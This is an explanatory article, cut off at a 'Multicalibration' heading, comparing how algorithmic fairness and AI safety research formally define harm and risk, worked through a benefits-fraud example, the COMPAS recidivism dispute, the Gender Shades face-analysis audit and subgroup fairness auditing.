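# Formal definitions of harm and risk in algorithmic fairness research and in AI safety research

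## What a definition of harm or risk has to settle

Algorithmic fairness research studies how automated decisions treat different people, mainly whether one group receives more of a model's errors or benefits than another. AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing accidents, acting against their designers' intentions or escaping human control. Both fields have produced formal definitions of harm and risk, which are conditions exact enough to compute whether a system meets them or prove that it does. These definitions often differ, partly over which events matter and partly because they use the same words in different senses.

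### Harm, hazard and accident

An invented example can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A benefits office pays support to 100 people. Before each payment, a model predicts which claims are fraudulent, and the office suspends payment on those claims until a clerk reviews them.

Harm is an outcome that is bad for someone, such as an honest claimant being unable to pay the rent because a payment did not arrive. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. The office's habit of suspending payments first and checking later is a hazard even in a month when the model makes no mistakes. An accident is a harmful event that the designer did not intend, such as a software fault that stops all 100 payments at once.

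Official definitions of harm vary in breadth. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write international safety standards, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* has a longer list for AI, which adds violations of human rights and the disruption of critical infrastructure. It also distinguishes an "AI incident", which leads to actual harm, from an "AI hazard", which could lead to harm. The choice of list matters for the honest claimant. A missed payment doesn't directly injure anyone's health, and whether it damages property is debatable, but it may well breach a legal right.

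Published lists of AI harms often fail to distinguish harm from risk. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, point to a Microsoft taxonomy that classes "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. Their own wording is also imprecise, because they describe risks as negative impacts that "will occur", when many risks never materialise.

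Researchers also differ on whether an accident must be unexpected. Leveson's 1995 book on system safety, as quoted by Ladkin, defines an accident as an "undesired and unplanned (but not necessarily unexpected) event" that causes at least a specified level of loss. The benefits office may know from experience that about ten honest people will lose a payment each time. Those suspensions can still be accidents under Leveson's definition, but not under one that requires surprise.

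Leveson defines a hazard more strictly than the definition above, as a system state that, together with some conditions in the environment, leads inevitably to an accident. Ladkin uses a toy system to show that "inevitably" is too strong. Three parts each move from stage 1 to stage 2 to stage 3, one random step at a time. The first two parts make up the system, and the third is its environment. A loss occurs when the three parts are at stages 1, 2 and 3 respectively. If they are at stages 1, 1 and 3, the loss happens if the second part moves next, but the first part might move instead. The loss is therefore not inevitable, and the system can have an accident without first passing through a hazard. The looser wording, a condition that *can* lead to harm, avoids this problem but counts a great many conditions as hazards.

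### The prediction table

After the clerks have checked every claim, the office can sort its 100 claimants by what the model predicted and what turned out to be true.

| | Claim is fraudulent | Claim is honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the claim | 15 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 25 |
| Model does not flag it | 5 (false negatives) | 70 (true negatives) | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

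"Positive" means only that the model predicted the event. Four rates come up again and again, and they differ mainly in what one divides by:

- The base rate is the share of people for whom the event occurs: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest claimants whom the model flags: 10 of 80, or 12.5%.
- The false negative rate is the share of fraudulent claims that the model misses: 5 of 20, or 25%.
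- Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are fraudulent: 15 of 25, or 60%.

The same ten wrongly suspended people therefore make up 12.5% of honest claimants and 40% of suspended claimants. An honest claimant wondering whether the next payment will arrive needs the 12.5% figure, while a clerk reviewing a suspended claim needs the 40% figure.

Precision also depends on the base rate. If fraud fell to 10 claims in 100 while the model and both its error rates stayed the same, the model would on average flag 7.5 fraudulent claims and 11.25 honest ones, and precision would drop from 60% to 40%.

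### Three things called "risk"

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. ISO/IEC uses this definition, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses a close variant. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act uses it too. For an honest claimant at the benefits office, the risk is a 12.5% chance of losing a payment of, say, £300.

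Defining risk as probability and severity combined doesn't specify how to combine them. *Definitions and Terminology* defines risk as the expected value of harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, and traces the idea to a 1711 paper by De Moivre. In the earlier example, this gives £37.50. But a 1-in-8,000 chance of losing £300,000 also comes to £37.50, and few people would regard the two as the same. One remedy is to keep the parts separate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a 1981 scheme by Kaplan and Garrick that records what can happen, how likely it is and what would follow. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) takes a similar approach to a hazard that fairness researchers would recognise, a language model whose biased output disproportionately harms or benefits different groups.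 Khlaaf rates its severity as critical and, separately, its likelihood as between one in a thousand and one in ten.

Machine-learning papers use "risk" for something else, the average penalty for a model's errors over a population. The name for this from here on is expected loss. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, write it in the standard way:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

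Here X is the information the model has about a person, h(X) is its prediction, Y is what actually happens, L is the penalty for the mismatch, and E is the average over the population. With a penalty of 1 for every error, the benefits model makes 15 errors on 100 people and its expected loss is 0.15. If the penalty is 4 for a wrongful suspension and 1 for a missed fraud, the model's expected loss rises to 0.45, and the office would do better to flag nobody, for an expected loss of 0.20. If the penalties are swapped, the model does better, with an expected loss of 0.30 compared with 0.80 for flagging nobody. The formula doesn't determine which penalties are right. Varshney and Alemzadeh object that L usually measures the distance between prediction and truth rather than an error's effect on a person.

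A risk score is a number that a model assigns to a person to predict an event. A claimant might get 0.7 for fraud, and the office might flag everyone above 0.5. The score doesn't measure how large the suspected fraud is or how badly a suspension would hurt the claimant. An honest claimant with a high risk score faces a high risk, in the engineers' sense, of losing a payment.

### Five questions

Is the benefits system harmful? The answer depends on five things that a formal definition either fixes or leaves open:

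1. Who suffers the harm?
2. Which outcome counts as harm?
3. With what baseline does one compare it?
4. What aggregation turns many people's outcomes into one number?
5. Under which assumptions does the result hold?

Whether the system is harmful depends on whose interests count. It harmed the ten claimants who lost a payment they were owed, but for someone who considers only public spending, it stopped fifteen fraudulent payments and did no harm. Whoever sets the penalty L has to choose a point of view, and the value of L doesn't show which one they chose.

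A definition also has to settle which outcomes count as harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh count an unwanted outcome as harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is a missed rent payment and clerks clear every honest claimant within a day, the office records no harm. The table also relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Its columns show what the clerks ruled, which may differ from what the claimants did. An honest person whom the model flags and a clerk wrongly convicts appears in the table as a true positive, which counts as a success.

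The baseline is the state of affairs with which one compares the outcome. Against a world with no fraud checks, the system leaves ten honest people worse off. Suppose, though, that it replaced clerks who used to suspend 18 honest claimants. The total has fallen by eight, so on that comparison the system does good. Yet if only six of the ten are people whom the clerks would also have suspended, the other four have a complaint that the falling total does not answer. (How to establish what would have happened to a particular person is a problem for causal models.)

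A definition of harm can also use the designer's intention as its baseline. The office asked for a model that flags suspicious claims and got one, so by that test there is no harm. Khlaaf argues against equating safety with meeting the designer's intent. In system safety engineering, a system can meet its specification perfectly and still cause harm, and equating the two lets builders avoid responsibility for that harm. The objection seems right for the ten claimants, who don't benefit from the system working as ordered.

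The choice of how to aggregate harm can reverse a verdict even if every other answer stays the same. Suppose 25 of the 100 claimants are over 60 and fraud is equally common at all ages, so that 20 older and 60 younger claimants are honest. Five of the ten wrongful suspensions fall on older claimants and five on younger ones. The overall false positive rate is still 12.5%, but it is 25% for the older group and 8.3% for the younger. A difference or ratio of this kind between groups is called a disparity, and here the ratio is 3. The rate could be even higher for a subgroup defined by several attributes, such as women over 60, but it would be calculated from fewer people.

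Varshney and Alemzadeh propose a limit of this kind, under which the risk of harm to a protected group should be at most 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. But their printed formula adds up the loss within each group without dividing by the group's size. With five suspensions in each group, the ratio is 1 and the benefits system passes. Dividing by group size makes the ratio 3, and the system fails. The divided version better fits their stated aim of protecting the group's members.

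Finally, a definition has to settle which assumptions it depends on. All these figures describe 100 past claims, and they hold for next year only if next year's claimants resemble last year's. A rule that lets self-employed people claim for the first time could break that assumption without anyone noticing. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that an average describes many cases, so an office that handles only a few may do much worse than its expected loss suggests. Proofs also depend on assumptions. For example, a proof that a robot will never hit a pedestrian may hold only for pedestrians who walk below a certain speed.

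### How the fields came to different answers

According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety and AI ethics consolidated as fields in the mid-2010s, with older roots in safety engineering and the ethics of technology. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller history and divides the subject into three parts.

Fair machine learning began when data-mining researchers became worried about bias. It grew after journalists at ProPublica reported racial inequalities in software for pretrial detention and legal scholars argued that such systems could break anti-discrimination law. AI safety began with the fear that AI systems might become capable enough to escape their designers' control. The third field, which Andrus and colleagues call human-in-the-loop autonomy, is the control of robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems that operate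 around people. It developed from robotics and control theory and adopted verification practices from industries such as aerospace.

Andrus and colleagues link fair machine learning to inequity, AI safety to extinction, and the control of autonomous systems to accidents. Each of these dangers largely determines the answers to some of the five questions. Extinction harms everyone, so comparing groups adds little. Inequity is a difference between groups, so defining it requires comparing them. An accident is a single event that can be defined without mentioning groups.

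Andrus and colleagues criticize each field for defining its problem piecemeal, with mathematical tools that still reflect the dangers it encountered first. For example, a fairness researcher who leaves the surrounding institution out of the model may treat a loan decision like a decision to detain someone before trial. The criticism rests on a reading of the fields' histories, not on a count of papers. Andrus and colleagues say that they do not cover any field's agenda exhaustively and that their third grouping is more speculative than the other two.

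From here on, "safety research" covers both AI safety and the control of autonomous systems. The term has no agreed boundary. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), sorted several thousand papers into safety and ethics, and *Whose Safety?* (2026) compares their labels with a second classification. The second classification put 81.1% of their ethics papers under ethics, but only 27.3% of their safety papers under safety. It put another 31.0% of the safety papers under reliability, which includes work on robustness and verification.

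The same fields also differ over what to do when a system fails. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) separates robustness, how likely a system is to fail, from resiliency, whether it can fail safely. On this account, AI safety researchers aim for provable benefit, meaning that an agent whose goals match human values should act well even in situations nobody foresaw. They therefore rely almost entirely on robustness, and if the agent still fails, the only recourse is to switch it off. Fairness researchers expect some failure because people dispute what fairness requires. They look for contestability, meaning that those affected can challenge a decision and have the system revised, and where this is impossible they may reject the technology. Engineers of autonomous systems work towards stability, a guarantee that the system returns to a desired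 state. They want a small chance that any part fails and enough redundancy that one failure does not bring down the rest.

Dean and colleagues apply this to consumer drones. For the control engineer, failure means a drone crashing into a person. For the AI safety researcher, it means many drones acting on poorly modelled goals. The fairness researcher worries about a camera that identifies people using a model trained on biased data, and may conclude that drones should not do surveillance at all.

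Both accounts describe the fields as they stood in 2021, when AI safety had no conference of its own, and some of the boundaries have since moved. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety, collected up to July 2025. They found shared work on interpretability, learning human values and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions), but a language model classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. That figure probably overstates any hostility, since a technical paper can be classed as disengaged just because it never discusses the other field's positions.

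## A pretrial risk score and error rates by group

The best-known dispute in fairness research concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica journalists concluded that it was biased against Black defendants and published their method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The tool's developer, Northpointe, analysed the same data and rejected that conclusion. The two sides mostly agreed on the counts but used different denominators to calculate error rates.

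### The scores and the arrests

Most defendants who enter jail in Broward County, Florida, answer a COMPAS questionnaire. As Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), the software uses more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history, but not race, to produce a risk score from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and its guide for practitioners describes the score as a prediction of a new offence within two years. Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial.

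The journalists obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% contained errors. The journalists counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. To calculate error rates, they used the 7,214 people with two years of records and treated any medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The table gives their counts for Black and white defendants and the rates calculated from them.

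| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share with a medium or high score | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
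| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were arrested again. Among those with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. Moving the cut-off doesn't remove the disparity. If only scores of 8 to 10 count as a prediction of reoffending, the false positive rate is 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

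Northpointe grouped defendants by score. Of the defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants had a new arrest, so the label meant roughly the same thing for both groups. On this basis, Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The gap was wider among defendants with a low score, where 35% of the Black defendants and 29% of the white defendants had a new arrest.

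### Three families of group criteria

Researchers have since sorted the possible comparisons into three families. In the formulas below, A is a person's group, S is the risk score, Ŷ = 1 means the tool flags the person, and Y = 1 means the predicted event happens. The vertical bar means "among people for whom".

Equal selection rates, which many papers call statistical parity or demographic parity, require the tool to flag the same share of each group:

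Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

COMPAS clearly fails this test, at 58.8% and 34.8%.

Equal error rates come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Their criterion of equalized odds allows the prediction to vary with group only so far as the outcome does:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

This condition makes false positive rates equal across groups when y = 0 and false negative rates equal when y = 1. A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only people with the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. For COMPAS, the good outcome is having no new arrest, so equal opportunity requires equal false positive rates, the comparison that attracted the most attention in Broward County.

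The third family requires a score to mean the same thing in each group. Calibration applies this to every value of the score:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every s

Equal precision, also called predictive parity, requires that the people the tool flags reoffend at the same rate in each group. A calibrated score can still have unequal precision, because one group's flagged members may score mostly 5 or 6 and the other's mostly 9 or 10. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and had equal precision at the cut-off the journalists used.

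The result depends on which groups one compares. Among people with high scores in Broward County, 61.2% of men reoffended within two years but only 47.5% of women, as ProPublica also reported. A score can therefore mean much the same thing for Black and white defendants and something different for men and women. (Groups can also overlap, which matters for face analysis.)

### Why the criteria conflict

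Chouldechova showed that the disparity in error rates follows from arithmetic once precision is equal and base rates differ. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. The tool correctly flags

true positives = pN × (1 − FNR)

and wrongly flags

false positives = (1 − p)N × FPR

Precision fixes the ratio between the two. If 60% of flagged people are true positives, there are 40 false positives for every 60 true ones. In general, the number of false positives is the number of true positives times (1 − precision) / precision, so

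(1 − p)N × FPR = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − precision) / precision

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives the identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the tool has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, it flags 300 of the 500 people who will reoffend. To have a precision of 0.6, it must also flag 200 of the 500 who won't, which is a false positive rate of 0.40. In the group with a base rate of 0.3, it flags 180 of the 300 who will reoffend and 120 of the 700 who won't, which is a false positive rate of about 0.17. This difference can arise without anyone intending it, and no adjustment can remove it while the precision, false negative rate and base rates stay the same.

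Chouldechova calculated that, at equal precision, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward County to the rate for white defendants would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to around 70%. She prefers, in at least some cases, to give up equal precision instead. In the invented example, both groups could have a false positive rate of 0.25 and a false negative rate of 0.4, but then precision would be 71% in one group and 51% in the other. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same label differently depending on the defendant's group.

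The identity concerns a single cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves. They use a strict form of calibration, under which 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 must have the predicted outcome. They also require the average score to be the same in both groups among people who will have the outcome, and among people who won't. These conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

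A short calculation explains why. Let y be the average score of people who will have the outcome and x the average score of everyone else. Under strict calibration a group's average score equals its base rate, so p = py + (1 − p)x, or

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in two groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means everyone who will have the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the conditions can hold even approximately only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Their theorem doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judges.

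Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that both can hold only with equal base rates or a random classifier. A group with base rate p has a selection rate of p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates match only when 1 − FNR equals FPR, which means the tool flags future offenders at the same rate as everyone else.

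### The criteria as definitions of harm

All three families use the other group as the baseline, and this makes it possible to satisfy some of them by treating everyone badly. A court that detains every defendant has equal selection rates and a false positive rate of 100% in both groups, so it meets equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues recognise that constant predictions pass their test, and they therefore look for the prediction with the lowest expected loss among those that pass. Their criterion doesn't determine the penalties in that loss. (Counterfactual fairness uses another baseline, the decision that the same person would have received as a member of a different group.)

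Equal selection rates can also conceal careless decisions about one group. A court would satisfy the criterion if it detained the white defendants most likely to reoffend and the same share of Black defendants chosen at random. A court that detained exactly the defendants who would reoffend would fail the criterion whenever the groups reoffended at different rates.

Calibration has a similar weakness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that wants to refuse loans to Black applicants. It scores everyone by postcode alone and ignores income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated. But if Black applicants tend to live in areas with more defaults, the bank can turn away nearly all of them, including many whose income and credit history would have qualified them.

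None of the criteria puts a price on an error. Chouldechova supplies part of what is missing with a simple penalty rule, under which defendants with a low score get the minimum penalty and the rest get the maximum. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference between the groups is then

(maximum penalty − minimum penalty) × (FPR of one group − FPR of the other)

If a low score meant release and a medium or high score meant 30 days in jail, then among Broward County defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants. If the score only led to an extra phone call from a supervisor, the disparity in error rates would be the same, but the harm would be slight. Courts also use some scores to decide who gets help staying out of trouble, and a false positive may then benefit the person. The formula does not specify how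 much a day in jail harms the defendant, who might lose a job or a home.

The outcome in the data is also a proxy, since courts want to predict crime but the records show arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people in the "no new arrest" rows probably did reoffend. This matters most if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups.

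For example, suppose 400 of 1,000 people in each of two groups commit a new crime. A tool flags 240 of them, along with 120 of the other 600, so the true false positive rate is 20% in both groups. Police then arrest 75% of the offenders in one group and 50% in the other, whatever their scores. Measured by arrests, the false positive rates are 26% and 30%, and precision is 50% and 33%. The tool treats both groups identically, yet it appears to treat the more heavily policed group better. (Badly chosen prediction targets cause similar trouble in health care.)

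### The objection from risk distributions

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that differences in error rates are poor evidence of discrimination, even when the data are perfect. Their argument concerns a group's risk distribution, meaning how its members' probabilities of reoffending are spread out.

Error rates can differ between groups as they did in Broward County even if a tool gives each person's exact probability of reoffending and a court applies the same threshold to everyone, detaining those at 50% or above. In a hypothetical group A, 50 people have a 60% probability of reoffending and 50 have a 10% probability. In group B, 20 people are at 60% and 80 are at 10%. On average, the court detains 20 of the 65 people in group A who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 31%. In group B it detains 8 of 80, or 10%. The false negative rate is 14% in group A and 40% in group B.

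Corbett-Davies and colleagues also give an economic justification for the single cut-off. Let c be the loss from detaining one person, expressed as an equivalent number of violent crimes. Detaining someone who has a probability p of committing such a crime gains p − c on average, so it is worthwhile only when p exceeds c. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the cut-off is 25%. Unlike the group criteria, this rule assigns weights to errors, although it gives all detentions the same weight and all violent crimes the same weight.

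Equalising false positive rates requires a different cut-off for each group. In the Broward County data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that, if 25% is the right cut-off, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is to use 17% for one group and 31% for the other. They assign the 17% to Black defendants, but this must be a slip, because a lower cut-off would raise that group's false positive rate, and they later describe the cut-off for white defendants as too strict. With the numbers swapped, the court would jail some white defendants whom it should release and release some Black defendants whom it should detain. Since most victims of violent crime know the offender, Black communities would suffer much of the harm from the mistaken releases.

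Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute a practical argument for equal error rates. Hardt and colleagues expect the criterion to shift the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better information. Corbett-Davies and Goel showed that a court could instead meet the criterion by using less information. They made the predictions for Black defendants steadily worse by merging people with low and high probabilities and giving them all the average probability. The false positive rates became equal when the scores distinguished a reoffender from a non-reoffender only 57% of the time, where 50% is chance.

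A group's false positive rate can also fall without the group being better off. Suppose police begin arresting members of group A for minor drug offences, adding 50 defendants who each have a 10% probability of reoffending. The court releases all of them. The false positive rate drops from 31% to 18%, but the court still wrongly detains 20 people, and 50 others now have arrest records.

One reply comes from Chouldechova's penalty formula, published the year before, which includes the error rates and the penalties but not the reasons the error rates differ. Under this formula, people who would not have reoffended are penalised more heavily in one group than in the other. The disparity also isn't confined to defendants with long records. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and still 1.72 times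 higher after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

The objection seems right if discrimination means a double standard, because groups A and B show that a large disparity can exist without one. It is less convincing about harm. An innocent member of group A is three times as likely to go to jail as an innocent member of group B, and the distribution of risk explains this difference but does not reduce the harm of being jailed. The objection also depends on accurate probabilities, which arrest data may not provide. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that people of different races who commit the same offence may face different chances of arrest, particularly for minor drug crimes, and suggest predicting arrests for violent offences instead. They also accept that detention might burden one group more than another, which could justify different cut-offs.

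### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers no longer argue much about the arithmetic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the now usual account that both sides were right but measuring different things.

Researchers still disagree about which measure should count as bias. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) notes that definitions of group fairness often rely on equal error rates. It also lists calibration and equal selection rates, and warns that improving one measure can worsen another. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes a 2018 article in which Megan Stevenson wrote that most other researchers do not use false positive rates to measure racial bias. The two statements may describe different disciplines.

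*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that racial profiling affects prior arrests, which tools like COMPAS use as a predictor. When profiling rather than behaviour led to the arrests, defendants can't lower their scores by behaving differently. Policing can therefore distort both the data used to make the prediction and the outcome researchers use to check it.

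*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) trains a new model on the Broward County data and assigns different weights to true and false positives and negatives. For each set of weights, it finds the best cut-offs, first without any fairness requirement and then under two versions of equal meaning, one that equalises precision and one that equalises the share of unflagged people who reoffend. The second version requires very different cut-offs for the two groups, so even the kind of criterion Northpointe favoured can mean holding defendants to different standards.

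## Face analysis and overlapping subgroups

The COMPAS dispute was about disparities by one attribute, race. Comparing people by a single attribute can understate or miss a disparity that affects those with a particular combination of two attributes. The best-known evidence comes from software that labels a face as male or female.

### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined how well face analysis software worked for women with darker skin. Existing benchmarks included too few of these women to tell. They made up 4.4% of the 500 people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark. The researchers therefore built a new benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin type, and the researchers labeled the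 first three types lighter and the last three darker. Darker women made up 21.3% of the new benchmark.

In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the error rates.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
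| Darker faces | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter faces | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The paper labels these rates as one minus precision. But for Microsoft and IBM, the last four rows average out to the overall rate when weighted by group size, so they appear to be the share of each group's faces that the system got wrong.)

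Checking for differences by gender alone or skin type alone would have shown a problem in all three products but understated its size. It would also have misled Face++ about who was affected. The company's product made far more errors on darker faces than on lighter ones, but nearly all of that difference came from women, and its error rates for darker and lighter men were almost the same.

Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa to check whether poor photographs might explain the results, since the African portraits varied more in pose and resolution. The 437 South African portraits were consistent and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women in this group and nobody else. Buolamwini and Gebru are more cautious about the cause, suggesting that skin colour itself may matter less than face shapes or ways of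 presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did worse. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker women and Kairos's 22.5%, although their overall error rates were 8.7% and 6.6%.

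A wrong gender label is a mild harm in most settings. Buolamwini and Gebru were also concerned about face recognition, which police use to identify suspects, because an error could lead to a false accusation. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the same concerns apply to face recognition.

### Passing every single-attribute check

Single-attribute checks were enough to show that something was wrong in the face audit, but in other cases they miss the problem entirely. Suppose there are 100 blue circles, 100 blue squares, 100 green circles and 100 green squares, and a rule accepts only the blue circles and the green squares. The rule accepts half of each colour and half of each shape, so comparing acceptance rates by colour or by shape shows no difference, even though it rejects every green circle and every blue square.

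In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give the same example with people, using a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. They call the problem fairness gerrymandering, and it can arise by accident as well as by design.

Requiring equal treatment of every possible subgroup would not work. The people whom a model misjudged are themselves a subgroup, with an error rate of 100%, so every imperfect model would fail. Kearns and colleagues instead require someone to choose a class of subgroups in advance, such as all combinations of certain attributes. Their definition then sets a tolerance, γ, and requires for every subgroup g in the class that

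(share of the population in g) × |rate in g − overall rate| ≤ γ

The rate can be the selection rate or the false positive rate. For false positives, the share includes only those members of g for whom the predicted event does not happen. The baseline is the overall rate, not another group's rate.

Each combination of colour and shape makes up 25% of the population and has a selection rate 50 percentage points from the overall rate, so the product is 0.125. For blue shapes as a whole, the product is 0. In the benefits office from the first section, 20 of the 100 claimants are honest and over 60. Their false positive rate is 25%, compared with 12.5% overall, so the product is 0.025. At the overall rate, 2.5 of these 20 claimants would have lost a payment, but five did. The extra 2.5 wrongful suspensions, divided by all 100 claimants, equal 0.025.

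### Searching for a mistreated subgroup

An auditor can check every subgroup when there are only a few, but 20 yes-or-no attributes give more than a million, one for each set of attributes people might share. Kearns and colleagues avoid listing them by turning the audit into a prediction problem, in which the auditor tries to predict the decision from the protected attributes alone. This requires each person's protected attributes, the decision and, to check false positives, the true outcome.

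The circles and squares show why this works. The rule accepts half of all shapes, so a blind guess about any decision is right 50% of the time. Knowing the colour doesn't help, and neither does knowing the shape. But someone who guesses "accepted" for blue circles and "rejected" for everything else is right 75% of the time. When a rule accepts half the population, a guess of this kind about a subgroup g is right with probability

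1/2 + 2 × (share in g) × (selection rate in g − 1/2)

For blue circles, this is 1/2 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.75. The same product appears in the definition, so a subgroup that badly violates the definition also predicts decisions well. (If the subgroup's selection rate is too low, the auditor reverses the guess.) To audit false positives, the auditor does the same with only the people for whom the event did not happen.

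This kind of prediction is hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that beats chance whenever some rule in the class does so by a clear margin. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always do this in a reasonable time, even for simple combinations of attributes. Ordinary machine-learning methods still often succeed on real data. Any subgroup they find proves a violation, but they may find nothing even when a violation exists.

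The same search can help train a fairer model. One algorithm, the Learner, fits a model, and another, the Auditor, looks for the subgroup with the largest violation. If the violation exceeds γ, the Learner adds a penalty for it and fits the model again. After thousands of rounds, the final system picks one of the resulting models at random for each decision, so two identical people can receive different decisions.

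Kearns and colleagues tried this on records of 1,994 American communities, predicting which ones had high rates of violent crime. They protected subgroups defined by weighted sums of 18 attributes, most of them concerning racial make-up and income by race. The trained models ranged from 12% error with a violation of 0.025 to 21% error with no measured violation, compared with about 30% error for always predicting low crime. A violation of 0.025 could mean, for instance, that a subgroup whose low-crime communities made up a quarter of the data had a false positive rate 10 percentage points from the average.

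The experiment provides limited evidence about harm to people because its subgroups consisted of places and the researchers measured both error and fairness on the training data. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), by the same team, reported tests on four datasets. Models trained to be fair on single attributes still treated subgroups substantially unfairly, and the new method greatly reduced this unfairness with a mild loss of accuracy.

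### Multicalibration

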